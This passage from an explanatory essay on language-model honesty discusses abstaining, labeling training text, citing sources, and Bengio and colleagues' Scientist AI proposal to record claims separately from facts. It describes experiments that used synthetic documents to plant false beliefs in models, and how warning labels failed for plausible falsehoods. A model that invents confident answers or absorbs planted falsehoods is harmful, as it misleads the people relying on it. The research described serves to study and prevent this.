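A good abstention also keeps the relevant information the model has. Karpowicz imagines a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not about how they ended. Its answer could include these facts and state that the outcome is unknown to it. A reader may find this less satisfying than an invented agreement to cut tariffs by 15%, and Karpowicz argues that training and human preferences favor the more complete story.

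### Keeping the sources apart

Labeling the training text is one way to make a model less likely to blend its sources. The experiment with aliases showed that a model can learn to use such labels, although the effect was small.

A label can also fail even when the model can recognize that the labeled document is false. Slocum and colleagues added a notice that labeled each of their documents as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts. Both versions made the models less likely to adopt obvious falsehoods, such as the altered law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Yet the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked directly whether they were trustworthy.

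Another kind of label worked. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose instructions described the facts as false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the falsehoods. This training tied the false answers to an instruction to pretend, whereas the notices only described the documents, and the model still had to learn to predict the false text that followed.

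Models could also cite the training documents behind their answers. A citation would show that the sentence about President Hoover came from 1930, but it wouldn't prevent a mixed biography like Dick Hanley's. When an answer follows from several documents, the model would also need to cite all of them and give the reasoning that connects them.

Even then, a citation can show only that the evidence supports an answer. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, software can check whether an answer stays within what a given body of evidence entails. This check doesn't depend on whether the evidence is true, so a supported answer can still be false. The false measles diagnosis, for example, would pass.

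*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating claims from facts more thoroughly. When a document asserts something, the proposed system, Scientist AI, would record that a particular author made the claim, along with details such as the date and place of publication, rather than take the claim as true. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would enter the training data as facts.

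This would remove the contradictions from the input. "A newspaper reported in 1930 that Hoover was president" is still true. On the damages panel, "judge I denied causation" and "judge II accepted causation" are both true, although the judges disagree. Merging such records is safe if they are accurate, but the result would show only what the judges thought, not whether the defendant's negligence caused any harm.

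Scientist AI would treat the truth of each claim as a hidden variable and estimate its probability from all the data. When an author asserts something, the system must consider its truth as a possible explanation for the assertion, along with any other explanations it generates. A single fact can then explain what many authors wrote. The goal is to approximate the probabilities given by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, to the data and the system's starting assumptions.

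One objection that Bengio and colleagues discuss is that nearly all text outside mathematics and science would count as claims, so the system would have little practice in judging facts. They reply that it would practice whenever it estimates whether a claim is true. This depends on two assumptions, which they acknowledge need testing: that facts will usually explain the data better than other hidden causes do, and that the distinction between claims and facts will carry over to new subjects.

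Another objection is that some claims may be neither true nor false. "Red is the best color" expresses a preference, so the system would record only that somebody said it. The same approach lets the system record moral claims without taking a position on whether they can be true. The argument for the system's accuracy covers only statements that are either true or false.

The proposal lists requirements but has no finished method for turning documents into records and no experimental results. Producing the records could introduce errors. For example, software that confuses the two women called Anna Blanc would attach accurate claims to the wrong person before training began. The system would also need probabilities that are consistent with one another, and *Latent Coherence* argues that proposals of this kind should measure this consistency directly.

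Recording who made each claim doesn't determine which claims to believe. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected Scientist AI's training data to mislead it, and they accept that its estimates can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting assumptions are bad. A consistent set of false claims would be especially difficult for it. In Krestnikov's experiments, ordinary next-word training usually gave true solutions no advantage over false ones that followed a single rule. Scientist AI might do better if it had measurements that contradicted the false claims, but many claims on the web can't be checked this way.

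Even when nobody is trying to mislead, the right conclusion can depend on how reliable the sources are, as it did for the damages panel. The three judges' votes don't show how often each judge is right, so Scientist AI would need other evidence, such as how they voted in cases where the facts later came out.
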